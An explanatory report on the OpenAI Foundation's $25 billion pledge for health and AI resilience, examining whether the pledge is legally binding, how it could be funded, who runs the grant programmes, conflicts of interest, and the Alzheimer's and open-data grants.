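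If the Foundation has sold shares to outside investors, it has shown that it can do what the next $24 billion will require. A gift from the company would be much weaker evidence, because a company that loses money can't keep making gifts on the scale required. The Foundation's Form 990 for 2026 should help show which happened, since the form separates donations from the proceeds of selling assets. If it comes out as late as the last one, it will be public in about December 2027.

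### Whether the charity should depend on one company

OpenAI sees the Foundation's dependence on the company as an advantage. Taylor argued in his original announcement that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for philanthropy. So far he has been right. If the Foundation had sold $25 billion of shares on the day of the recapitalization, it would have given up shares worth about $53 billion at the autumn 2026 valuation.

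Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reported a comparison with California's nonprofit health insurers, which became businesses in the 1990s. Those conversions put the charitable money into new foundations with their own boards, separate from the companies that had generated it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that OpenAI's charity and company are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

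Owning a large part of one company does not necessarily ruin a foundation. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and uses its wealth to fund research on a huge scale. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle that the Danish foundation, unlike OpenAI's, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. OpenAI would not give The Chronicle a timeline for its $25 billion commitment.

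Taylor's argument is better as a defence of the Foundation's long-term wealth than of this commitment. A higher share price makes a fixed $25 billion easier to pay, but the Foundation could already afford it when its stake was worth $130 billion. The gains would add to the rest of the stake, which the Foundation hasn't committed to anything specific. But a steep fall could delay or shrink the grants, so recipients would bear much of the risk of holding OpenAI stock without any right to the gains.

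That risk also affects the two halves of the commitment differently. Medical research takes years and needs steady funding, whatever happens to the price of AI shares. Taylor's view has some merit for AI resilience, because if AI becomes far more powerful, society will need more protection from it and the Foundation will probably be richer. But a serious accident involving OpenAI's models could increase the need for protection and wreck the share price at the same time.

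A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model, but doing so could reduce the value of the shares that pay for the Foundation's grants. The California memorandum requires safety decisions to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors might still let the share value influence them without meaning to, perhaps by telling themselves that the grant money would save lives.

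Selling shares gradually and keeping the proceeds in cash and bonds would ease most of these concerns. If the Foundation raised the whole $25 billion at the autumn price, it would still have about nine-tenths of its shares, along with its warrant and its control of the company. It would miss some gains if OpenAI kept growing, and it would have to avoid selling too many shares in a weak market. Protecting the grants from a crash seems worth those drawbacks, and the Foundation could begin by selling a few billion dollars' worth of shares as soon as it finds willing buyers.

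## Whether anyone could hold the Foundation to the sum

The Foundation can afford to give $25 billion, but nobody seems able to force it to. It must use its assets for its charitable mission, but within that limit its directors decide how much to give, when and to whom. They no longer have that discretion over an individual grant once the Foundation has signed an agreement with the recipient.

### Why there is no contract

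Under American law, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives or promises something in return. Taylor made the $25 billion statement as chair of the board, in a post addressed to the public. He named no university, hospital or laboratory, and nobody gave the Foundation anything in exchange. A cancer researcher who sued would be unable to identify which part of the $25 billion belonged to her, as the court would require.

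Courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the other side gave nothing in return, provided someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. Charities have used this rule to collect pledges. If a donor promises a hospital $5 million for a new wing and the hospital starts building, a court may well make the donor pay. A few state courts enforce such pledges even when the charity has not relied on them.

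But the donor made a promise to the hospital itself. If a laboratory had hired ten scientists in November 2025 because it hoped for a grant from the Foundation, it would have relied on a general announcement that promised it nothing, and a court would probably find that reliance unreasonable.

No donor could insist on the spending either. Donors to a charity can attach conditions to their gifts, but the Foundation got its shares in exchange for its old claim on profits. Nobody is known to have given the shares on condition that they fund health or resilience work.

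A signed grant agreement is much stronger, because it names a recipient and an amount, and usually sets out when payments are due and what the recipient must do. For example, the Foundation might agree to pay a university $2 million a year for five years to build a health dataset and share it openly. If the university does the work but the Foundation stops paying after two years, the university can sue for the remaining $6 million.

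The commitment can therefore become binding one grant at a time. 凤凰网 reported $1 billion in approved grants. Even if recipients had signed agreements for all of that money, the Foundation would have paid or legally promised at most 4% of the $25 billion.

### What the law does require

The Foundation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, sets out its charitable purpose. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the board must make sure the Foundation carries out that purpose. The directors also owe duties of loyalty and care to the Foundation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. Loyalty means putting the mission ahead of their own interests, and care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Tax law also forbids a charity from enriching its insiders.

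These duties protect the money from misuse, but courts generally let a charity's directors decide how best to spend it. The duty of loyalty could even work against the commitment. If the directors came to believe that $10 billion of the money would do more good in education, they would owe their loyalty to the mission, not to the figure Taylor announced.

The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

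| What the Foundation might do | Would it break the commitment? | Would it probably break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the $25 billion over 50 years | No, since there is no end date | No |
| Spend it all on health and nothing on resilience | Yes | No |
| Stop at $8 billion and move on to education | Yes | No |
| Give almost nothing for decades while its assets grow | Yes, in any ordinary sense | Possibly, if it had in effect abandoned its purpose |
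| Refuse to pay a signed grant after the recipient has met the terms | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Sell shares cheaply to one of its directors | Not necessarily | Yes |

One of the attorneys general would also generally have to bring the case, and both have said they are watching. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". The threat is credible if directors enrich themselves or neglect the mission, but much less credible if the Foundation announces $25 billion and gives only $8 billion to good causes.

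### What the two attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general could have made the commitment enforceable by including it in their conditions for the recapitalization, but California did not. Its memorandum doesn't mention the $25 billion, set a minimum payout or require the Foundation to report its grants. The closest passage, in the introduction, says only that OpenAI looks forward to bringing benefits to California through a nonprofit with "the potential to be one of the largest nonprofits in the world", and gives no amount.

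The conditions in Delaware's statement of no objection seem much the same. When the Delaware Department of Justice announced the statement, it listed eight commitments, covering control of the company, its mission, safety decisions, the Foundation's access to the company's technology and notice of governance changes. None concerns how much the Foundation gives away. Jennings said she was pleased that OpenAI had committed to use its resources "to benefit the public", but she gave no figure.

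Not For Private Gain went through both documents soon afterwards and matched 17 paragraphs of the Delaware statement to equivalent ones in California's memorandum. None of the 17 is about grants. The coalition carefully identified which parts of the outcome the attorneys general had required, but it described the $25 billion only as something OpenAI had announced, and cited Taylor's post. The Delaware statement is therefore very unlikely to contain a spending requirement.

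Some of California's terms could still help an attorney general press the Foundation. Members of the board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. Bonta's staff could use these meetings to ask how much of the $25 billion the Foundation had paid, but the answer need not become public. The memorandum requires the company, not the Foundation, to report publicly at least once a year on its own progress towards the mission.

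The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Under another clause, the memorandum contains all the agreed terms, and no other understanding on the subject, "oral or otherwise", binds the parties. If OpenAI had given Bonta's staff a private assurance about the $25 billion, this clause would make that assurance hard to enforce as part of the deal.

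### Why the 5% rule does not apply

Congress imposed the 5% payout rule on private foundations because a rich family could otherwise take a tax deduction and leave the money invested forever. The Foundation is exempt from this rule as long as it remains a public charity.

Hospitals and universities are public charities because of what they do. Many other charities must show broad public support, and one common test is based on their sources of support over five years. At least a third should come from the public or government, although a charity can sometimes pass with as little as 10% if other facts show that it is answerable to the public. A single private donor's gifts generally count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity that fails two years running usually becomes a private foundation. Charities report which test they rely on, and their figures, in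 Schedule A of Form 990.

The Foundation could pass this test despite holding $167 billion of stock, because neither a rise in the value of its shares nor a gain from selling them counts as support. If it relies on this test, it can stay a public charity with fairly small donations, provided its other income is small too.

The test could therefore affect how the Foundation raises cash, because dividends and large donations from the company would make it harder to pass, while selling shares would not. Suppose the Foundation received $1 billion in dividends from the company over five years and had no other investment income. Dividends count towards total support, so it would need $500 million in qualifying public gifts to reach one-third, or about $111 million to reach 10%. A large donation from the company would cause a similar problem, since most of it would add to the total without counting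 as public support.

If the Foundation lost its status, the 5% rule would require it to pay out about $7 billion a year, based on the value of its shares at the end of 2025. It would also owe a 1.39% tax on its investment income, including gains from selling shares. That would come to nearly $350 million on $25 billion of gains.

The limit on business holdings would be a bigger threat. A private foundation and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. With its Class N stock, the Foundation would be far over the limit and might have to give up control. It could argue that the company itself carries out the charitable mission, which might exempt the shares from both the limit and the payout rule. That would be hard to argue for a business that also exists to earn money for Microsoft and other investors.

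The Foundation thus has a strong reason, unrelated to avoiding the payout rule, to remain a public charity. Grants for almost any charitable purpose would satisfy the rule, so it would also be a poor substitute for the commitment. The Foundation could pay out $7 billion a year without spending anything on disease or AI resilience.

### What the accounts would show

Under US accounting rules, a charity that unconditionally promises money to a recipient must record the amount as a liability, even if the payments are years away. It owes nothing if it only intends to give the money.

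If the Foundation announces that it will spend $10 million on cancer research, it records nothing in its accounts. If it then promises a particular laboratory $10 million over five years, with no conditions, it immediately records roughly the whole amount as a liability, less a discount because the money will be paid over time. If the promise instead depends on the laboratory recruiting 1,000 patients, and the Foundation can keep the money otherwise, it records no liability until the laboratory has substantially met that condition.

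By this test the $25 billion is an intention, because the Foundation has not promised it to anyone in particular. Its 2025 tax return supports this reading. A large charity normally records the full amount of an unconditional promise as a grant in the year of the promise. If the Foundation had treated its October 2025 announcement as such a promise, its grants for that year would have exceeded $25 billion. They came to about $41 million, according to the New York Times report excerpted on Slashdot.

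The report gives the Foundation's assets but not its liabilities. The Form 990 has a separate line for grants payable, where promised but unpaid grants should appear. The 2026 figure will be more informative because the Foundation approved most of its large grants that year. Audited accounts, which California requires of most charities with revenue of at least $2 million a year, could also disclose conditional promises that are not yet liabilities. Together, the form and the accounts would show how much of the $25 billion the Foundation owed to someone.

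### The Musk trial and the critics' petitions

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, several months after the announcement. The suit concerned the $38 million he had donated in the early years and did not seek to enforce the $25 billion commitment. His lawyers argued that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) identified his two claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

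Musk wanted the defendants to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion and the court to undo the for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without specific conditions and that he had sued too late, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers accuse OpenAI of deception in close of mega-trial* (2026). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

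A win for Musk could have transformed the Foundation's finances, but it would not have given anyone a right to the $25 billion. His case depended on what he and OpenAI had understood when he donated to it, and the commitment involves no such donor.

The main petitions against the restructuring came too early to address the commitment. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, also written before the two attorneys general made their decisions, opposed the later plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

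The Not For Private Gain coalition welcomed the plans for the commitment in November 2025, provided OpenAI carried them out well. But none of the five indicators it chose for judging OpenAI over the following year measured the amount or pace of grants. They were mostly about whether the Foundation's directors were independent and whether its safety committee had enough staff. The coalition may have been right about what mattered most, but its choice left the $25 billion without much organised scrutiny.

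### Promise or statement of intent

The commitment can reasonably be read as a real promise. Taylor chaired the board and chose a specific figure. The Foundation has repeated the figure since, and some time after the health programme was renamed in March 2026, it said on its home page that it had "made an initial $25 billion commitment across two programs". The past tense suggests that the Foundation thought it had already bound itself, at least morally.

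The timing also supports this case. Taylor announced the commitment the day after California signed its memorandum and the same day Delaware issued its statement. He wrote in the same post that OpenAI had made several changes after talks with the two offices. If OpenAI had used the $25 billion to persuade them that the deal was good for the public, it would be unfair to treat the figure afterwards as a loose aspiration.

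California might have a legal argument if OpenAI told Bonta's office that the Foundation would spend $25 billion while privately having no such plan. Bonta's consent depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, so he could argue that OpenAI had obtained it with false information. But there is no public evidence that the figure came up in the review, and Taylor did not list it among the changes. The board also would not have lied if it sincerely planned to spend the money and later changed its mind.

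The case for calling the commitment a statement of intent is stronger, mainly because OpenAI was signing binding terms that same week and could easily have added a paragraph about grants to the same memorandum. In it, OpenAI accepted detailed conditions on safety and on control of the company, and even agreed that the contract for the company's free support could not end without the Foundation's consent.

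The Foundation had few staff, and its shares were hard to sell, so it had good reasons not to promise the full $25 billion. But it could have promised part of it, such as a minimum of $500 million a year for health and resilience starting in 2027. That would have cost less than 0.4% of its stake annually at the October 2025 valuation.

The Foundation could still do this by adding a minimum to the California memorandum, if the attorney general agreed. It could also sign ten-year agreements with research institutions, or transfer some of its shares to an independent charity that had to spend the proceeds in the two areas. By early December 2026, it had not announced any such arrangement for the $25 billion as a whole.

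## Who runs the programmes and how grants are chosen

Nobody outside the Foundation can make it spend $25 billion, so whether it does depends on the people inside it. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked what system the Foundation had set up for making grants and got no answer. Two months later, Taylor named five senior hires, and the Foundation has been recruiting staff to work under them since.

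### The people hired in 2026

| Person | Job at the Foundation | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Trefethen | Head of Life Sciences and Curing Diseases | Oversaw more than $500 million in grants at the funder Coefficient Giving |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Head of AI Resilience | Co-founder of OpenAI, where he worked for over a decade |
| Anna Makanju | Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy | Vice president of global impact at OpenAI |
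| Robert Kaiden | Chief financial officer | Senior roles at Deloitte, Twitter and Inspirato |
| Jeff Arnold | Director of operations | Early OpenAI employee; also held senior roles at Oracle and Dropbox |

Trefethen and Zaremba run the two programmes the $25 billion is for. Trefethen was a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where he looked for neglected problems in which a dollar could save or improve the most lives. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), he backed sickle-cell screening, omega-3 for malnourished children and a vaccine against strep A, which he says kills 600,000 people a year.

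Heath reported that Zaremba led OpenAI's early robotics work, started the team behind what became its reasoning models, and left frontier research for the Foundation only in March. Zaremba was using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guide to the new job.

Later hires are harder to trace. Lennart Heim, known for research on computing power and AI policy, became Director of AI Resources in Zaremba's programme. Abhishaike Mahajan, who co-wrote the September announcement on health data with Trefethen, seems to have joined the health team. The Foundation hired more staff in 2026, according to a New York Times report excerpted on Slashdot, but the excerpt gives no headcount.

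In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and listed more than 20 openings on its careers page. By late November it listed 14. It had probably filled some of the roles no longer listed, such as head of talent. But it was still looking for someone to lead its Alzheimer's work, seven months after announcing its first Alzheimer's grants.

The most important vacancy is for an executive director. Taylor wrote in March that the board was searching for one, and it had still named nobody when Inside Philanthropy checked in June. As of late November, none of the ten headlines on the Danish version of the OpenAI Foundation's news page announced an appointment. The careers page did not list the job either, though boards often fill such posts through search firms.

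Without an executive director, the board presumably makes decisions such as whether the next $500 million should go to Alzheimer's disease or to preventing pandemics. Many board members have demanding jobs elsewhere. Taylor, for instance, runs the AI startup Sierra, and Altman runs OpenAI. One member, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, is a very experienced philanthropist who led the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. Even so, the vacancy may well have delayed a decision on how to split the $25 billion.

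### From an idea to a payment

The Foundation has not published a full account of how it chooses grants. Its job advertisements are the best substitute, but they describe how new employees should work, so it may have chosen earlier grants differently.

According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, High-Burden Diseases*, health staff research possible areas, develop "investment theses" about where the Foundation should focus, and then look for projects that fit. A university laboratory's chances of getting $5 million to build an open dataset on tuberculosis, for example, would depend first on whether staff had chosen to work on that disease.

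Outside scientists have some influence at this stage. In April, Trefethen thanked "external scientific reviewers" for helping inform the initial strategies on Alzheimer's. He did not name them, so the public cannot check whether they have ties to OpenAI or to the institutions that received grants. He did not say whether they scored individual proposals, as outside reviewers do at many government funders.

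There seems to be no open call for applications in either health or AI resilience, though a laboratory could email the health team. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen published some criteria for researchers seeking grants. They want data that are "connected", "scarce" or "direct", and expect most of the datasets they fund to have one or two of these properties. Connected data, for example, follow a biological process through several steps rather than just one.

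In AI safety, the staff are supposed to go further and help create new organisations. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, an advertisement for a founding grantmaker, lists finding the right founders and giving them their first money among the job's duties. This makes sense in a young field, where an open call might attract few groups able to spend $10 million well. But this approach favours people the staff already know or can easily find.

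If the staff like the tuberculosis project, health staff assess its scientific value, the quality of its data and whether the laboratory can do the work. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Grant Operations*, the person in that job also checks the recipient's finances, governance, legal compliance and reputation. Large funders routinely check reputations, but a cautious employee at this one might see a loud critic of OpenAI as a reputational risk.

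The model safety officer then makes "grant recommendations to the board", and health staff probably do the same. The Foundation has not disclosed whether the full board or a committee votes, whether small grants need a vote, or how often directors reject recommendations.

The directors probably rely heavily on the staff. If the $1 billion approved by early December consisted of grants averaging $10 million, the board would have had to consider 100 grants in eight months, or about three a week. The OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab*, an advertisement for a job in economics research, calls for documents that let leadership trust the choices "without reviewing every proposal". That job is outside the $25 billion commitment, but the same shortage of time must affect the health and resilience programmes.

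Once the board approves the grant, the head of grant operations negotiates an agreement with the university and makes sure all approvals are in place before any money is paid. They also track payments, read the laboratory's reports and agree changes if the work falls behind. The head of grant operations reports to Kaiden.

The Foundation was still trying to fill this job in August, four months after Trefethen announced that it was finalising more than $100 million for Alzheimer's research. Other people must have handled the paperwork for those grants. By late November the Foundation was advertising for a grant operations director instead, so it may have hired a head or changed the title.

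The head of grant operations also keeps a register of the Foundation's grants. If a public version listed each grant's recipient, amount, approval date and payments, readers could answer most questions about progress towards the $25 billion. The Foundation has published a full list of recipients for at least one fund. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million from the community fund. But Mahajan and Trefethen described just three projects as examples of their $125 million in health data grants. In June Zaremba promised to share more than $130 million in resilience grants "soon", but no headline on the news page in late November announced a list of recipients.

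### Giving AI as well as money

The Foundation also wants to give its grantees AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes a team that would obtain "the work AI systems can perform" and direct it to the Foundation's mission. In practice, this means access to models, computing power and tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies usually charge for.

The Foundation wanted at least two programme officers for this team. One would specialise in partnerships, which would include managing the relationship with the OpenAI company and exploring deals to buy or rent computing power. This officer would also deal with other suppliers and work with finance staff on how to pay for the deals.

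A cybersecurity group, for example, might want to use AI agents to search small hospitals' software for weaknesses. If it received $2 million in cash, it would have to find a supplier and might struggle to get enough computing power when demand is high. The Foundation could negotiate for many grantees at once and probably get a better price. The new team would also study whether giving AI directly does more good than giving cash.

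Such deals could send charitable money back to OpenAI, as Mowshowitz feared. If the Foundation paid the company $2 million for the cybersecurity group's access, the company would get that money as well as the possible future customer it might gain by giving the access for free. The company has a duty to give the Foundation free models, but it isn't clear how far that extends to grantees. Buying from several suppliers would reduce this risk, and the advertisement mentions suppliers "across the market".

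For safety researchers, access to models matters even more than the price. A group that tests OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour may need more access than ordinary customers get. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, so it is unusually well placed to obtain that access. But a group that relies on the company for access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

The staffing makes this harder, because the model safety officer will report to Heim "for the moment" and Heim's team is also responsible for the partnership with the company. Heim could be asking OpenAI for computing power while his staff recommend a grant to one of its toughest critics. A separate manager for safety grants would mostly solve this, and the phrase "for the moment" suggests the Foundation may intend to appoint one.

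### Directors on both boards

Most of the Foundation directors who receive grant recommendations also oversee the company. At the recapitalization, seven of the eight directors had a vote on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, to its own board and the company's. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board. If nobody has left, the Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom vote on the company's board.

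Christiano is an unusual choice for a board that critics consider too close to OpenAI. From 2017 to 2021 he led the company's research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government job he would keep out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

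When he joined, he wrote that rapid AI progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and permanent loss of control, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying a TechCrunch report. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano could be very useful when the board considers a grant for independent safety testing, because he knows the field and has said publicly that current efforts fall short. But he has only one of 11 votes, and he might have to recuse himself from the decision if the Alignment Research Center applied for money.

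Directors with a conflict of interest often leave the room during a vote, which works when only one or two people have the conflict. If all nine directors who vote on the company's board stepped aside from a vote on a grant that might hurt the company, only Kolter and Christiano would remain. The Foundation has not explained how it handles such cases. It could delegate them to a committee whose members have no role at the company, but it would need to appoint more independent directors first.

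### Whether the Foundation would fund work that troubles OpenAI

Critics worry that people with ties to OpenAI will avoid grants that could cause it trouble. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spent. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits during its legal battle with Musk, looking for links between him and its critics. A small charity that wants money from the Foundation might reasonably hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

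Employees can censor themselves without being ordered to. Fortune reports that AI companies already face lawsuits over whether chatbots worsen mental illness, so an employee might leave out a study of that question and recommend one on how chatbots help teenagers with homework. Both studies would fit the resilience programme, and outsiders would never learn about the one the employee left out.

Former OpenAI staff may also share the company's view of the future. Zaremba told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that society must be resilient to the outcomes. Someone who thinks this way may be more willing to fund protection against AI's effects than campaigns to delay AI itself. Financial interests could add to the problem, since co-founders and early employees may still own valuable shares in the company. Taylor did not say in March whether Zaremba or Arnold owned any.

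The Foundation says it operates independently of the company, and its choice of staff partly supports this. Trefethen built his career outside the company, and outside scientists advised him. Zaremba knows how advanced models work and has publicly urged rival AI companies to test one another's models for safety. A resilience programme run entirely by people who had never worked at an AI company would have its own gaps in knowledge.

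The best evidence of independence so far is that the Foundation funded at least one known critic. In the first round of community grants, it gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the critical Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition.

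But this grant was only about 1% of a $40.5 million round, it came from outside the $25 billion commitment, and the Foundation made it before hiring its current programme heads. The 2026 community fund is similar evidence, because its grants are unrestricted and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. The Foundation has not published an equivalent rule for health and resilience grants as a whole, where the sums are much larger.

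The health grants also look fairly independent of OpenAI's products. One recipient, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, uses its own AI models to design proteins, and OpenAI's competitors will be able to use much of the data the Foundation is paying for. This counts against the suspicion that the health programme is mainly a way to sell ChatGPT. But an Alzheimer's laboratory is unlikely to discover anything that would embarrass the company, so these grants cannot show how the Foundation would treat work that might embarrass it.

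A conflict of interest is most likely in the resilience programme, which is run by Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. In a June essay, he called for independent institutions to evaluate model safety. This is encouraging, since they would inevitably test OpenAI's models too. Critics would have much less reason to worry if one of these institutions used the Foundation's money to publish damaging findings about those models and the Foundation then renewed its grant.

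## What the health programme funds

By early December 2026 the Foundation's health programme had announced more than $225 million in grants. More than $100 million went to Alzheimer's research in April, and more than $125 million to open scientific data in September. Most of the money pays for laboratory work and datasets, so any resulting new drug is probably a decade away.

### The three focus areas

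In his March note, Taylor named three starting areas for the programme: Alzheimer's disease, public data for health, and deadly or disabling diseases that receive too little research funding. The third has made the least visible progress. Taylor said it would begin with a workshop where AI researchers and disease experts would look for promising projects. The Foundation does not seem to have said whether the workshop took place, and it has announced no grants in this area.

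The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement, *Program Director, High-Burden Diseases*, sets two conditions for a disease to qualify. It must cause more than 500,000 deaths or 25 million DALYs a year, and market failures must have left research on it underfunded. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one lost year of healthy life. Someone who dies 30 years early loses 30 of them, and someone who lives for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of their health loses two. The funding condition probably rules out more diseases than the death and DALY thresholds do. Lung cancer kills far more than 500,000 people a year, but drug companies already spend heavily on it. The Foundation's own examples of high-burden diseases are tuberculosis, newborn mortality, stroke and hepatitis B.

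This area has been the slowest, which is a little surprising because Trefethen spent his previous job looking for neglected problems. Alzheimer's research is well funded by comparison. *How AI Is Changing the Pace of Discovery* (Costa, 2026), a blog post for the chip maker NVIDIA, puts the US National Institutes of Health's yearly funding for Alzheimer's research at $3.9 billion, seven times what it was 15 years ago. The Foundation's first $100 million equals about nine days of that funding.

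### AI for Alzheimer's

Trefethen chose Alzheimer's partly because it is such a hard problem. Death rates at any given age have fallen sharply for heart disease, infections and some cancers. But the rate for Alzheimer's has risen slightly since 1960, according to a Foundation news release reported by Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. Trefethen thinks the disease has many causes that interact over decades, and that AI can help untangle them. He called Alzheimer's "a clear test" of what AI can do for human health.

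His plan has five parts, which he calls layers, and the Foundation is pursuing all of them at once. He did not list the six institutions that would share the money, but they are probably the six whose people his post names or quotes: Arc Institute, the Institute for Protein Design, Mass General Brigham, EvE Bio, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Harvard Medical School.

#### A causal map of the disease

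Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, wants to find out which combinations of risk factors cause Alzheimer's. Its co-founder Patrick Hsu says there are hundreds of genetic and environmental risk factors. Nobody could test every combination in a laboratory, because 300 risk factors would make 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three.

Arc's answer is active learning, in which an AI model helps to choose the next experiment. Its scientists work with brain organoids, tiny pieces of human brain tissue that they grow from stem cells. With some invented numbers, the cycle might go like this:

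1. The scientists use data from patients to choose 500 promising pairs of risk factors.
2. They disturb the organoids accordingly, for instance by switching off a gene and adding a chemical that causes inflammation.
3. They measure how the cells change, such as which genes become more or less active.
4. They train a model on these results and use it to predict the effects of the other 44,350 pairs.
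5. They pick the next 500 pairs from the predictions, choosing ones where the model is least certain or where diseased cells look likely to recover.
6. They run those experiments, compare the results with the predictions, and retrain the model.

After ten rounds, the laboratory would have tested about 11% of the pairs. If the model had become good at predicting each new batch before the scientists measured it, they could put some trust in its predictions for the untested pairs. Silvana Konermann, Arc's executive director, says the aim is to find changes that move a cell from a diseased state back to a healthy one. Those changes would suggest drug targets.

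The organoids are the weak point, because they are usually only months old and lack a normal blood supply, while Alzheimer's develops over decades in a whole brain. A model could predict how organoids behave very well, and its predictions about people could still be wrong. Arc Institute had already won support in 2025 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors, for similar work on AI models that predict how cells respond to disturbances. That project should help the Alzheimer's work start quickly, but it will make it harder to tell what the Foundation's money added.

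#### New drugs designed with AI

David Baker, the Nobel laureate who directs the Institute for Protein Design, says his team has already used its AI models to make molecules that attach to, alter or break down targets important in Alzheimer's. The Foundation wants the institute to work with neurologists and neuroscientists at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston.

AI is used at the start, when a model proposes a protein shaped to bind its target. Researchers then have to make the protein and test whether it works safely in cells, tissue and animals. They also have to get it into the brain, which keeps most large molecules out. Trefethen believes that drugs designed with AI will succeed more often "over time", but he accepts that only laboratory tests can show whether he is right.

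Baker also directs the science of a separate project on AI-designed biology in Seattle. UW Medicine's *AI BioDesign project aims to adapt nature's design rules* reports that the project has $95 million in funding from another foundation. Some of Baker's remarks in the article are about how to test what AI proposes, the stage where designed drugs will have most of their difficulties.

#### Open datasets on what drugs do

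EvE Bio, a nonprofit set up to build scientific datasets, tests large numbers of compounds against many biological targets. Its machines put tiny amounts of each compound into plates of small wells and record how strongly it acts on each target. The results are like a huge table, with a row for each compound and a column for each target.

Researchers can train an AI model on that table to predict what a new compound will do, including effects its designers did not intend. They can also use the table without AI, for example to look up whether an existing heart drug acts on a protein involved in Alzheimer's.

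Trefethen also wants to expand studies that follow people for many years, and to help biotech companies open up data they have already collected. The long-term studies could make up for some of the organoids' weaknesses, because they record how the disease develops in patients.

#### Biomarkers

A biomarker is something doctors can measure in the body that indicates a disease or its progress. UCSF will look for better ones in patients' blood and other samples, using AI to find patterns across many measurements. The first approved blood test for Alzheimer's came in 2025, and Trefethen thinks broader measurements of blood proteins could reveal much more.

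Better biomarkers could make Alzheimer's trials faster. If patients' memory scores take two years to show whether a drug works, but a blood protein shows it after six months, researchers can abandon ineffective drugs a year and a half sooner. They could also learn about Alzheimer's by taking blood samples from patients in trials of heart drugs.

But a drug can improve a biomarker without helping the patient. Merck's verubecestat sharply lowered amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but did not slow their decline. UCSF will therefore need to show that any new biomarker predicts how patients fare.

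#### Off-patent treatments

Some cheap treatments may already help with Alzheimer's, but companies have little reason to pay for trials if they cannot charge a high price afterwards. Trefethen's examples are lithium orotate and an old shingles vaccine. Bruce Yankner of Harvard Medical School found that low doses of lithium orotate reversed signs of the disease and restored memory in mice, and he hopes it will do the same in people.

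To find out, researchers would need to give some patients lithium orotate and others a placebo, and compare their memory over time. Trefethen did not say how large such a trial would be, when it would start, or whether part of the $100 million would pay for it. AI has a minor role here. He suggests using it to analyse anonymised patient records and people's online reports of treatments they have tried, which could help researchers choose what to test next.

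This may be the most useful of the five layers in the short run. Doctors already know a good deal about lithium's side effects, and a trial could give a clear answer, even if disappointing. It is also a good use of charitable money, because companies are unlikely to fund such a trial.

### Public data for health

The September grants fund data on many diseases. Mahajan and Trefethen described three projects, which differ a lot in how much they depend on AI.

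#### OpenADMET

ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which describe how the body handles a drug and how the drug can harm it. A compound that kills cancer cells in a dish is no use as a pill if the liver destroys it before it reaches the tumour. OpenADMET will measure these properties for many compounds and publish the results so researchers can train AI models to predict them.

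It will also run blind competitions. For example, the organisers might publish the chemical structures of 1,000 compounds, keep the laboratory measurements secret, and score teams' predictions against those measurements. This prevents teams from adjusting their models to fit the results. The competitions follow the example of CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 made its breakthrough.

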